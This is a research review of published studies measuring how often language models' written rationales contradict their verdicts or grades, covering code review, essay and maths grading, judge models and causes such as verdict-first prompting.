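Half of the programs were correct, so a perfect reviewer would answer "No" half the time. Claude is missing because Jin and Chen give no total for it, but they describe its contradictions as more evenly split between the two directions than the other models'.

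These rates are low enough for auditor error to matter. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2% of sound outputs, those errors alone would account for almost all of the 61 contradictions it found in its own outputs. Auditor error is less likely to explain the higher rates for Gemini and Mistral, though they could easily be a percentage point or two too high.

### Opposite directions

Of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, 93% were rejections with a rationale that supported approval. The opposite, an approval with a rationale that described faults in the code, made up 88% of Gemini's 147 contradictions, 73% of Llama's and 72% of Mistral's. Jin and Chen interpret GPT-4o's pattern as a sign that it gives more conservative verdicts under richer prompts without finding concrete reasons to reject the code.

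Of GPT-4o's contradictory rationales, 93% accompanied a "No", but so did about 92% of all its rationales. The 93% is therefore close to the share expected if contradictions were equally common among approvals and rejections. A fairer comparison would divide the number of contradictions among approvals by the total number of approvals, and do the same for rejections.

| Model | Rejections whose text approves | Share of all rejections | Approvals whose text finds fault | Share of all approvals |
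|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57 | 2.3% | 4 | at least 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 | 1.0% | 129 | at least 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 1.0% | 72 | at least 33% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 44 | 2.0% | 114 | at least 15% |

The figures for approvals are minimums because some approvals under the full prompt may have come without a rationale.

In this comparison, all four models rarely contradict their rejections, and GPT-4o does so at least as often as the others. The models differ in how often they contradict their approvals. Llama approved only about 215 programs in 2,948 attempts, and at least a third of those approvals came with a complaint about the code. A team that looked only at the approved code would therefore see contradictions far more often than Llama's overall rate of about 3.4% suggests.

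GPT-4o is the exception, with four contradicted approvals out of about 350. In the clinical study, by contrast, GPT-4's "Yes" verdicts were the unreliable ones. The two studies differ in model, task, prompt and auditor, so it is unclear from them whether GPT-4o behaves differently from GPT-4 or code review leads to a different kind of error.

### Asking for a repair

Jin and Chen compared the explain prompt with the full prompt, which adds a request for corrected code. Their counts for this comparison combine contradictory and unclear rationales. The table converts these counts into rates, again with a range for the full prompt.

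| Model and benchmark | Explain prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all three | 24 (1.7%) | 39 (2.7–3.0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, all three | 185 (12.6%) | 128 (8.7–13.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 60 (5.6%) | 89 (8.3–10.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QuixBugs | 4 (5%) | 16 (20–27%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B, QuixBugs | 2 (2.5%) | 18 (22–33%) |

Four of the five models gave more rationales that failed to support the verdict when the prompt asked for a repair. The increase was small for GPT-4o and very large for the open models on QuixBugs, although QuixBugs has only 80 outputs per prompt.

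Jin and Chen describe Gemini as more self-consistent on HumanEval and MBPP under the full prompt, but that prompt did not require it to explain any of the about 514 programs it approved. Since most of Gemini's contradictions are approvals that list faults, a prompt that stops asking for reasons after a "Yes" would lower the count even if Gemini's reasoning stayed the same. On MBPP, the combined rate was 13.2% under the explain prompt and could be as high as 13.8% under the full one. On HumanEval, it fell from 13.4% to between 7% and 11%, depending on the denominator.

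The prompts also changed the verdicts. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when it only had to answer, 59% when it also had to explain, and 73% when it had to explain and repair. On MBPP the figures were 36%, 74% and 88%. At the same time, it almost stopped accepting faulty code. Gemini's false rejection rate on HumanEval changed much less, from 26% to 23% and then 34%. Asking for reasons made GPT-4 more likely to answer "Yes" on the clinical records and GPT-4o more likely to answer "No" in code review, so the effect has no fixed direction.

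### Testing the repair instead of reading the rationale

Jin and Chen used the proposed repairs to build a filter against false rejections. When a model answers "No" and supplies corrected code, the filter runs both the original and the corrected version on the benchmark's tests and on further tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. There are four outcomes:

- Both versions pass and give the same results. The repair was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to "Yes".
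- The original passes and the repair fails. The model broke working code, and the filter changes the verdict to "Yes".
- The original fails and the repair passes. The filter keeps the "No".
- Both fail. The filter goes back to the benchmark's own tests and has the model judge again, with the failed tests in view. After two unresolved rounds it keeps the original verdict.

Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. But accepted faults rose slightly, for example from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o on HumanEval.

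The filter is attractive because a computer can check a proposed repair but usually can't check a paragraph of reasons. It would catch a reviewer that rejects sound code and then proposes a "fix" that changes nothing. But it acts only on rejections, so it would miss every contradiction that accompanies an approval, and these made up between 72% and 88% of the contradictions in Gemini, Llama and Mistral. Jin and Chen don't report contradiction rates after filtering.

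The gains also depend heavily on the benchmark's tests, which largely define what counts as correct code. A team that already had such tests could run them on the original program and skip the model's verdict. Where no tests exist, which is the situation the study is meant to examine, the filter would have only the tests that GPT-4o generates. Jin and Chen acknowledge that weak tests would let faulty code through, and the effect is clearest on QuixBugs, which often has few tests.

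### Question answering and sentence pairs

Outside clinical records and code, most figures cover more than contradiction. Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) report some of the highest in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*. They asked GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus short questions about whom a pronoun refers to, such as who "he" is when a guard admires a writer because "he was the best at writing romantic novels". Two of the researchers judged the answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets, and they agreed closely (0.89) on a shared sample of 200.

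Liu and colleagues found that when the answer came first, the rate of what they call self-contradictory reasoning was 18% to 60% for GPT-3.5, 24% to 50% for Mistral 7B, and 2% to 12% for Claude 3 Opus. The pattern was similar when the reasoning came first. Theirs is one of the few labelling studies to try both orders.

Their definition covers three cases:

1. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer.
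2. Faulty reasoning followed by a correct answer.
3. Reasoning whose steps conflict with one another.

The first case is closest to a contradiction. In the example about the guard and the writer, the model's steps established that the guard admired the writer's novels, but it answered that "he" meant the guard. The second case is often not a contradiction. One model decided that "his" referred to an attendant because "his" indicates a man, which is a poor reason but does support the answer.

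The first case, correct reasoning with a wrong answer, can be no more common than wrong answers. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 was right 86% of the time and had a self-contradiction rate of 60%. At most 14% of its outputs can belong to the first case, so at least 46% were right answers that the researchers flagged for some other reason. Claude 3 Opus got every question right on two datasets when the prompt included worked examples, so none of its flagged outputs there (2% and 4%) can belong to the first case. The second case may still include real contradictions, where the reasoning points to the wrong person and the answer names the right one. The study doesn't separate those from merely weak reasoning.

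Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as an auditor of these outputs. Its F1 score was 52.2%, compared with 66.7% for people. The audit covered more than contradictions, so the score does not directly apply to GPT-4o in the code study, but it is a reason to distrust small differences in rates measured by a model auditor.

An earlier study, *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022), came closer to measuring how often rationales contradict labels. It measured "consistency", meaning whether a human reader would see the model's prediction as following from its explanation. It tested OpenAI models, including GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, on a synthetic question-answering task and on E-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with written explanations. E-SNLI is used for natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another,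 conflicts with it or does neither. For E-SNLI, the study reports consistency but not whether the explanations were factual, because many depend on common knowledge that the two sentences do not contain.

Subtracting the consistency score from 100% gives only an upper limit on the contradiction rate, because the remainder also includes unclear explanations. The models are so old that their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

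### Detecting machine-written text

In *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) had models decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text and explain the decision, using an answer format that put the label before the explanation. Three student researchers then marked each explanation as accurate or inaccurate, with close agreement (a kappa of 0.84). These marks come close to a count of how often explanations contradict their labels, but they don't quite measure that.

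In a sample of 200 texts per model, GPT-4o gave an accurate explanation with a wrong label for 10 texts (5%), Qwen2 72B for 14 (7%), and Llama 3.3 70B for 17 (8.5%). Ji and colleagues interpret these as cases where the explanation identified the right reasons but the final classification was wrong. In some of them, the explanation probably does contradict the label.

The 5% to 8.5% range may not measure contradictions, though, because annotators were instructed to judge whether an explanation correctly justified the model's decision, as well as whether it was logical and relevant. An explanation that justifies a wrong label agrees with that label. It might draw the wrong conclusion from real features of a text, such as formal language. The count also omits contradictions that accompany correct labels. The range is better evidence that wrong labels can come with sound observations than that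 explanations contradict labels.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* reports a similar pattern. Explanations of wrong predictions tended to cite more opposing evidence across its datasets, whichever simple classifier served as the reference. However, the paper compares the words in the explanations, not the conclusions they reach.

### Content moderation

No one has counted how often rationales contradict labels in content moderation, although the outputs needed to do so exist. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) had GPT-3.5 moderate 1,000 comments from each of 95 communities on the discussion site Reddit. For each comment, the model returned a decision on whether to remove it, the rules it violated, a severity rating from 1 to 5 and an explanation, in that order. The median accuracy was 64%. The researchers examined why GPT-3.5 disagreed with human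 moderators and found that it often missed personal attacks, but they did not check its explanations against its own decisions.

This format would make some contradictions very easy to find. A short script could count every case where the decision is to keep a comment but the output lists rules the comment breaks, so no auditor would be needed. A decision to keep a comment with a severity rating of 5 may also be a contradiction, although a severe rating is weaker evidence than a named rule.

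Kumar and colleagues also gave Llama 2 a related task, rating how toxic a comment was. They found that 56% of its responses contained no valid structured output and only 32% were usable, so a contradiction rate for that model would cover less than a third of them.

### Where the figures stop

I found no published contradiction rate for fact-checking, hiring or credit decisions. Karvonen and Marks read models' reasoning about job applicants, but they looked for mentions of race and gender, not for conflict with the verdict. The gap matters most in hiring and credit, where an applicant may receive the rationale as the official reason for a refusal.

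No contradiction rate was found for a frontier model released in 2026. The newest model in the table below is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its only usable figure comes from a single benchmark and counts unclear rationales together with contradictions. The clinical and code-review studies used short prompts that asked for the verdict first, so their figures may not apply to a system that reasons at length before answering.

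The table lists the measured rates together with the wider measures that people might mistake for them.

| Task | Model | Output order | Auditor | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive impairment, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verdict first | Not stated | 87 outputs per prompt | 0–11.5% |
| Metastatic cancer, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verdict first | Not stated | 188 outputs per prompt | 1.6–9.6% |
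| Code review, Jin and Chen | GPT-4o | Verdict first | GPT-4o | About 2,740–2,870 outputs | 2.1–2.2% (estimate) |
| Code review, Jin and Chen | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict first | GPT-4o | About 2,430–2,950 outputs | 5.0–6.0% (estimate) |
| Code review, Jin and Chen | Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict first | GPT-4o | About 2,820–2,950 outputs | 3.3–3.5% (estimate) |
| Code review, Jin and Chen | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Verdict first | GPT-4o | About 2,670–2,950 outputs | 5.4–5.9% (estimate) |
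| Code review, MBPP only, Jin and Chen | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict first | GPT-4o | About 840–1,070 outputs per prompt | 5.6–10.6%, including unclear rationales (estimate) |
| Pronoun questions, Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | Verdict first | Two of the researchers | 50 outputs per dataset and prompt | 2–60%, including faulty reasoning beside correct answers |
| Human or machine text, Ji and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2 72B | Verdict first | Three student researchers | 200 outputs per model | 5–8.5%, accurate explanation beside a wrong label |
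| Content moderation, Kumar and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Verdict first | None | None | Not measured |
| Fact-checking, hiring, credit | None | None | None | None | No rate found |

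## When written comments and grades disagree

A grade has no natural opposite, and most feedback lists strengths and faults but not how much each is worth, so a written comment usually fits several grades. An auditor therefore needs a rubric (a written scheme of what earns marks) or a tolerance (the largest gap that still counts as agreement), and preferably both, before calling a comment and a grade contradictory.

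### One comment, five possible grades

Suppose a model marks a pupil's report on how fast sugar dissolves. The rubric has ten points:

- 2 for a clear hypothesis
- 3 for a method that another pupil could repeat
- 2 for complete measurements with units
- 3 for a conclusion that follows from the measurements

The model comments: "Clear hypothesis. The measurements are complete and have units, and the conclusion follows from them. The method never gives the water temperature, so nobody could repeat the experiment."

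The first two sentences directly imply seven points, but the score for the method is unclear. If the rubric allows partial credit, a flawed method could earn 0, 1 or 2 points, for a grade of 7, 8 or 9. If each criterion is all or nothing, the grade can only be 7.

| Stated grade | No rubric | Partial credit | All or nothing | Partial credit, one-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Defensible | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
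| 6 | Defensible | Contradiction | Contradiction | Fits |
| 7 | Defensible | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 8 | Defensible | Fits | Contradiction | Fits |
| 10 | Doubtful | Contradiction | Contradiction | Fits |

Without a rubric, even a 4 is defensible, since a strict teacher might think an experiment nobody can repeat is worth very little. With a rubric, the comment fits grades from L to U. If the tolerance is t, a stated grade s contradicts the comment when s < L − t or s > U + t. Here L is 7 and U is 9, so with a one-point tolerance, no grade from 6 to 10 contradicts the comment.

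As the last row shows, the tolerance allows full marks even when the model has described a fault, so an auditor may want a separate rule that any named fault prevents full marks. If a comment is so general that the rubric would allow almost any grade, no grade can contradict it, and the rationale is unclear.

### How closely people's comments fix their grades

Any tolerance for disagreement between comments and grades should at least allow for what careful human graders do. Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, studied 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language. Six people with English teaching experience graded the reviews out of 10 on nine criteria, such as the choice of sources and the flow of ideas, and could add a comment to each score.

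One assessor wrote "Decent number of citations" beside a 6, a 7 and an 8. Another wrote "Appropriate use of connectors" beside a 7 and an 8. A third used one stock phrase of praise, almost always with an 8 but once with a 9. Wang and colleagues found that scores for a repeated comment mostly stayed within a point of each other, so the spread from 6 to 8 is unusual. The comments were very short, and the assessors may have had reasons they didn't write down.

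One assessor also graded the same review twice by accident, four days apart and without access to the first scores. The two sets of scores agreed on five criteria and differed by one point on the other four. An audit that required exact agreement would count such differences against a model, although an experienced person produced them on the same text.

A detailed marking scheme reduces the spread between graders' marks. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a second person regrade 50 high-school mathematics answers using the same step-by-step scheme as the first expert. The two marks were identical for 82% of the answers and never differed by two points or more. A tolerance of one point is probably enough for a scheme like that, while a loose ten-point rating of writing quality may need two.

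Wang and colleagues also tested whether low scores came with more criticism. They used a language model to list the problems each comment named, then calculated the rank correlation between the number of problems and the score. A correlation of −1 would mean that comments naming more problems always came with lower scores, and 0 would mean no relation. They compared three of the human assessors with three models from 2024, asking each model the questions in three different ways.

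| Assessor | Comments that name a problem | Correlation of score with number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Human B | 97% | −0.17 |
| Human C | 56% | −0.46 |
| Human F | 63% | −0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | −0.38 to −0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | −0.46 to −0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | −0.23 to −0.42 |

GPT-4o and Gemini matched their scores to their criticisms about as well as human assessors C and F did. Llama 3 matched them less closely. Human B had the weakest correlation, but commented on only 24% of the criteria, nearly always to point out problems. The measure is crude because three misplaced commas count for more than a missing argument, and even with a moderate correlation, many individual comments could still not fit their scores.

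All three models named a problem in every comment, whatever score they gave (middle column). An auditor who treats a criticism beside a high grade as a sign of contradiction will therefore flag many sound outputs.

### Earlier evidence from essays

Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, tested whether the grades GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave school essays were consistent with their explanations. To see whether harsher language went with lower scores, they measured the tone of the explanations with VADER, a program that rates the sentiment of social-media posts from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). They also sorted the essays by whether the explanation mentioned no language mistakes, some mistakes, or mistakes with an emphatic word such as "several". If the grades matched the explanations, scores should fall from the first group to the last.

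Kundu and Barbosa conclude that both models reliably detected spelling and grammar mistakes and seemed to take them into account in their scores. This is evidence that a model's comments and grades are at least somewhat related. But the finding is a trend across many essays, and a few badly mismatched pairs would hardly affect it. Tone is also a weak guide to the implied grade, because a model can be polite about a failing essay.

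GPT-3.5 graded 1,783 argumentative essays much lower than two human raters did, averaging 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 6 while they averaged about 4.3. Its scores correlated only weakly with theirs (0.23 and 0.21), while the two raters' scores correlated at 0.72 with each other. A model's harsh comments can match its harsh grade even when that grade is far from the one a teacher would give.

*Rationale Behind Essay Scores* (Chu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a grade can be predicted from written comments. GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1 8B wrote an assessment of each essay against the rubric, and five smaller models learned to predict human scores from those assessments alone. Most of the smaller models reached over 80% of the agreement with human graders that they achieved when they read the essays, but one, Pegasus, reached only 40% to 50%. The results suggest that an auditor could infer an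 approximate grade from a rubric-based comment. They don't show how often comments and grades contradict each other, because the comments and the scores came from different models.

### True or false compared with 0 to 10

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares the two kinds of verdict directly. Its judge models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with about 3 billion parameters, and the larger GPT-OSS-20B. They graded answers that two even smaller models gave to medical and scientific questions during training. The two judges, two answering models and two subjects make eight settings.

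In the standard setup, the judge received one answer and one criterion at a time, wrote a critique, and then returned "true" if the answer met the criterion and "false" otherwise. The researchers changed one feature of this setup at a time and had GPT-OSS-120B check each critique against its verdict, using the rules described earlier.

When the judges gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, a smaller share of critiques supported the verdict in seven of the eight settings. The sugar example would lead us to expect this, because a critique that identifies one missing requirement is enough to decide between true and false but is compatible with several ratings.

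Some of the difference probably comes from unclear critiques rather than contradictory ones. Under the rating prompt, the judge had to identify the important missing or partly satisfied requirements whenever it gave less than 10, but it did not have to mention what the answer had done well. A critique that says only "does not mention the dose" could accompany a 3 or an 8, and the auditor counted vague critiques as inconsistent. The auditor also allowed for small variations in ratings, which would have reduced the number of inconsistencies it counted. The study reports only one consistency figure, so these effects cannot be separated.

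Ratings did better on a different test, in which the researchers had the judges grade the same answers five times and compared the verdicts. Ratings were more repeatable than true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings. But the scoring method made ratings look steadier, because a change from 7 to 8 lowered the agreement score by only a tenth of a point, while a change from true to false lowered it by a full point. Also, a judge that gives nearly the same rating each time can still write a critique that doesn't explain the rating.

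### Verdict first or critique first

The study also compared two orders, one in which the judge wrote its critique before its verdict and one in which it gave the verdict first. In seven of eight settings, the critique and verdict agreed more often when the verdict came first. One might expect the opposite, since a judge that writes its critique first has it in view when it decides.

Part of the gain from the verdict-first prompt may come from shorter critiques. The researchers describe the prompt as changing only the order, but it also asks for a "brief justification", where the standard prompt asks for an explanation of why the answer does or does not meet the criterion. A judge writing a short critique has less opportunity to mention something that undercuts its verdict.

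Verdict-first judges correctly identified more of the criteria that an answer satisfied and fewer of those it failed, a shift towards favourable verdicts. For an ordinary criterion, the auditor's rules make a "true" verdict harder to support than a "false" one. Verdict-first judges therefore gave more of the verdicts that are harder to support but were still more consistent, which strengthens the finding.

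Winning in seven of eight settings is weaker statistical evidence for verdict-first than it sounds. If order made no difference and the settings were independent, verdict-first would win at least seven of eight about 3.5% of the time. But the settings are not independent, because the same two judges appear in all of them. The count also does not measure the size of the difference.

The researchers suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weak judge's verdict, and that writing the verdict first prevents this. They offer this to explain why verdict-first judges were better at training other models, but it does not explain the consistency result. A verdict anchored by a bad critique is wrong but still agrees with the critique, so an auditor would pass the pair.

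Wang and colleagues tried the same reversal on essay scores. When GPT-4o wrote its comment before its score instead of after, 96% of the scores stayed within a point of the originals. Rerunning the model with randomness switched on changed the scores by about as much. For Llama 3, 81% stayed within a point. These figures don't measure whether the scores fitted the comments, but they suggest that for some judges the order of writing has little influence on the grade.

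### Many criteria in one call

Judging every criterion separately takes a lot of compute, so developers often put the whole rubric into one prompt and ask for a critique and a verdict on each item. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, this substantially reduced consistency for the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, and had mixed effects for GPT-OSS-20B.

The smaller judge also became more lenient. It returned "true" more often at every position in the rubric, with the largest increase for criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. This may account for some of the lost consistency. For example, a criterion might require an answer to recommend a doctor's visit and name two warning signs. If the judge writes that the answer recommends the visit but names only one sign, then returns "true" as it has for the surrounding items, its comment contradicts its verdict. Auditing "true"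 and "false" verdicts separately would show whether this happened.

Accuracy also fell in seven of eight settings, so batching made the verdicts both less accurate and less consistent with the critiques. Wang and colleagues saw no such loss in larger models. Whether they asked about their nine essay criteria in one call or nine, the correlation between scores and named problems was similar: −0.48 and −0.51 for GPT-4o, −0.46 and −0.48 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and −0.27 and −0.23 for Llama 3. This correlation is a coarser test than checking each critique against its verdict, but together the two studies suggest that the problem lies more with small judges than with batching in general.

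### When consistency does not pay

A developer might hope that the most self-consistent judge would also be the most useful one. The rubric study tested this by using the judges' verdicts to train the answering models. For each answer, the program calculated a reward

r = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0),

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, negative for undesirable behaviour, and zₖ is 1 if the judge returned "true" and 0 otherwise. The critique does not appear in the formula. Training discards it, so a contradiction does harm there only when the verdict is the wrong half.

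Ratings, the less consistent format, trained better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. This is probably because the training method relies on score differences between several answers to the same question. Ratings separate those answers, whereas true-or-false verdicts leave many of them tied, with nothing to learn from.

Verdict-first judging, the more consistent order, also had the best or joint-best result in 12 of 16 comparisons. Many of the margins were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the clearest gains came with the weaker judge. The more consistent method was therefore also the more useful one here, but not in the other comparison. The considerations are different for a student or patient who reads the critique, because that is the part they will act on.

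### Naming the error and giving the marks anyway

Mao and colleagues provide the most striking examples of a judge whose comment and grade seem to disagree. Their benchmark contains 224 real exam answers from high-school students to 14 mathematics problems. Experts marked each answer step by step. Four models then received the problem, the reference solution, the marking scheme and the student's work, and had to reason through the answer before giving a mark.

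| Grader | Same mark as the expert | Two or more points away |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |
| Second human grader, on 50 answers | 82.0% | 0% |

These are errors of accuracy, and the table does not show whether the comments matched the marks. On that question, Mao and colleagues describe four 14-point answers that Gemini graded far too generously.

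| Problem | What Gemini wrote | Gemini's mark | Expert's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometric function | Identified a "Major Error" in the simplification, then credited the later steps | 11 | 2 |
| Sequence, first student | Part 1 correct by a valid alternative method, part 2 missing | 7 | 1 |
| Triangle | Solution completely correct, although some algebra was not written out | 14 | 9 |
| Sequence, second student | Noted an incomplete proof and a mistake in a sum | 10 | 5 |

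In the trigonometry answer, the student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, so the rest of the answer analyzed the wrong function. Gemini called this a major error but applied the principle of "error carried forward", by which a grader does not deduct points for the same mistake twice. It gave full credit for two calculations and partial credit for the rest. It also noted that the wrong function had the same minimum as the right one over the interval. The expert judged that the error invalidated the later parts and gave 2 points.

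Someone who read only Gemini's comment, which gives full credit for some things and partial credit for others, would guess a fairly high mark, so by that test the comment is consistent with its grade. Someone who also had the marking scheme, and accepted the expert's reading of it, would infer a grade near 2 from the error the comment names. On that reading, the comment's argument supports a higher grade than the facts it reports.

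The second sequence answer is similar. Gemini took off one point because the student had checked only the first few terms, which does not prove a rule for all of them, and three points because the student had dropped the first term from a sum. Its marks of 6 and 4 add up to its total of 10. Its comments match its grade, and the dispute is entirely over how many points to deduct for each fault.

Mao and colleagues draw the same lesson from these two cases, that the failure lies less in detecting errors than in deciding how many marks to deduct for them. In the other two, the comment is as generous as the mark. Comparing Gemini's comments with its grades would therefore probably pass all four outputs, though every mark was at least five points too high. An auditor could catch more by working out the highest mark the marking scheme allows given the faults in the comment, which is the upper limit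 U from the sugar example.

The cases illustrate a pattern, but nobody has measured how common it is. Mao and colleagues chose them from the 64 answers on which Gemini's grade was at least two points off. They classified 26 as disputes over how severely to punish a mistake, 20 as logical gaps that Gemini treated too lightly and 18 as disputes over missing steps or presentation. The categories do not show how often Gemini had named the fault. For instance, the second sequence answer counts as a logical gap, although Gemini had described the gap.

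More written reasoning did not help. When Gemini was told to verify the student's work before scoring, the share of its marks that were two or more points off rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. The share was 33.9% when Gemini first followed the student's own line of reasoning, and 31.2% when the mark was decided by a vote among several runs.

### Overall verdicts and their own sub-scores

Gemini's part marks at least added up to its total. Many judge models give several sub-scores and then an overall verdict with no fixed formula linking them, so the verdict may not match the sub-scores. Because sub-scores are numbers, researchers can measure this mismatch without interpreting written comments.

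Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this for Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that uses a judge model to compare chatbots' answers to 500 difficult questions. The judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, with a short justification for each. It then considered how much each criterion mattered for the question and gave an overall preference, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The researchers turned all six judgments into scores from 1 to 5 and fitted an equation:

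overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

They also tried a more flexible equation that included squares and products of the sub-scores. The unexplained share is the part of the variation in overall scores that the better of the two equations could not reproduce. It would be zero if the judge always used the same weights, and 100% if the sub-scores had no bearing on the verdict.

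| Judge model | Unexplained share of the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues interpret the high shares of unexplained variation as judges failing to implement their own rubric. That is partly fair, but a sensible judge could also leave some variation unexplained. The prompt asked it to weigh the criteria for each question, so it might rightly care most about correctness in a physics problem and about style in a wedding speech. One set of weights for all 500 questions would fit such a judge badly. But GPT-4o-mini had the same instruction and left only about a quarter unexplained, so shifting weights could account for DeepSeek's 90% only if DeepSeek varied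 them far more than GPT-4o-mini did.

Formatting failures are another possible cause. When the parser could not extract an answer from a judge's output, it recorded "no preference". A judge that often broke the required format would therefore be assigned ties that its sub-scores could not predict, which would make it look incoherent.

The unexplained share can include both contradictions and reasonable verdicts, so it is also not a contradiction rate. A judge that prefers answer A on all five criteria and then declares B the winner has contradicted itself under any weighting where doing better on a criterion counts in an answer's favour. A judge that prefers A on three and B on two may reasonably choose either. Counting verdicts like the first would be easy because it requires no auditor and no tolerance.

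The benchmark's final output hides all of this. Arena-Hard Auto converts the individual preferences into a ranking of chatbots, much as chess federations rate players from their wins and losses. Feuer and colleagues found that, after this conversion, the simple equation based on the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the overall results. Someone who read only the leaderboard would conclude that the judge had followed its rubric.

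## How a contradiction is produced

A model that gives its verdict first can contradict it by then writing reasons for the opposite verdict, while a model that reasons first can end with a verdict that doesn't follow from its reasons. The two orders therefore produce contradictions for different causes, and some further causes come from the answer format developers request.

Researchers have shown some of these causes by experiment, changing one thing and observing how the output changed, while others rest on a correlation or a conjecture. Often researchers have shown that some feature of the prompt changes the label, but nobody has checked whether the rationale changes with it.

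### When the verdict comes first

Suppose a model is screening an applicant for a payroll job who has experience but lacks a certificate, and it has to write its verdict first. After reading the advert and her file, it gives "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.4. A program that always picks the most probable token will print "accept", and one that samples according to these probabilities will print "reject" in about four runs out of ten. The model has not written any reasoning yet, so any weighing of her experience against the missing certificate has to happen inside the network while it computes that one token.

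The model then writes the rationale, and the probability of each token depends on the case, the label and the sentences so far. The case and the label may favour different text. Her file makes "six years' experience" a likely phrase, while the word "reject" makes "no certificate" more likely. The contradiction rate for this applicant is

P(accept) × P(rationale implies reject | accept) + P(reject) × P(rationale implies accept | reject).

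If a model answers "accept" with probability 0.6 and "reject" with probability 0.4, and its rationale contradicts 1% of the accepts and 10% of the rejects, the overall contradiction rate is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 4.6%. Always taking the most probable token would lower the rate to 1%, because the model would never answer "reject". A cause can therefore affect the rate by changing which verdict the model gives or how often the rationale contradicts that verdict.

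The rationale usually agrees with the verdict. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40%. Testing whether a number is prime takes more steps than a model can carry out while computing one token, and GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the questions right. Whenever either model was wrong, it went on to justify the wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

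The researchers then put each false claim to the same model in a new conversation, without the original label. GPT-4 recognized 87% of its false claims as false, and ChatGPT recognized 67%. So the models had supported their labels with statements that they mostly rejected when asked about them separately.

Zhang, Press and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text coherently, and what normally follows "No" is an explanation of the "No". Their experiment supports the hypothesis but does not settle it, because whether 13 divides 9,677 is also an easier question than whether 9,677 is prime. A stricter test would be to swap the label by hand and see whether the reasons change to support the new one. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) describes a similar intervention on a different token, in which forcing a model's reasoning on school mathematics problems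 to begin with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First" changed how long the reasoning ran. This shows that one early token can affect a lot of later text, although the experiment measured the length of the reasoning and not its conclusion.

When Zhang, Press and colleagues made token selection more random, error rates stayed about as high, so an unlucky draw of the label does not explain the wrong answers. Telling the models to think step by step reduced errors much more. They then answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime-number questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong.

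### When the case outweighs the label

Occasionally the rationale follows the facts of the case instead of the verdict. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt that told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, the model answered correctly in all 100 runs. Jo then put the same instruction into the prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, among more than 60 lines of other directions such as "Lead with specifics". With one user profile in that prompt, the model recommended driving in none of 20 runs, and with another in six. One output began "Short answer: Walk." and then gave a full analysis that correctly identified why the car must be at the wash.

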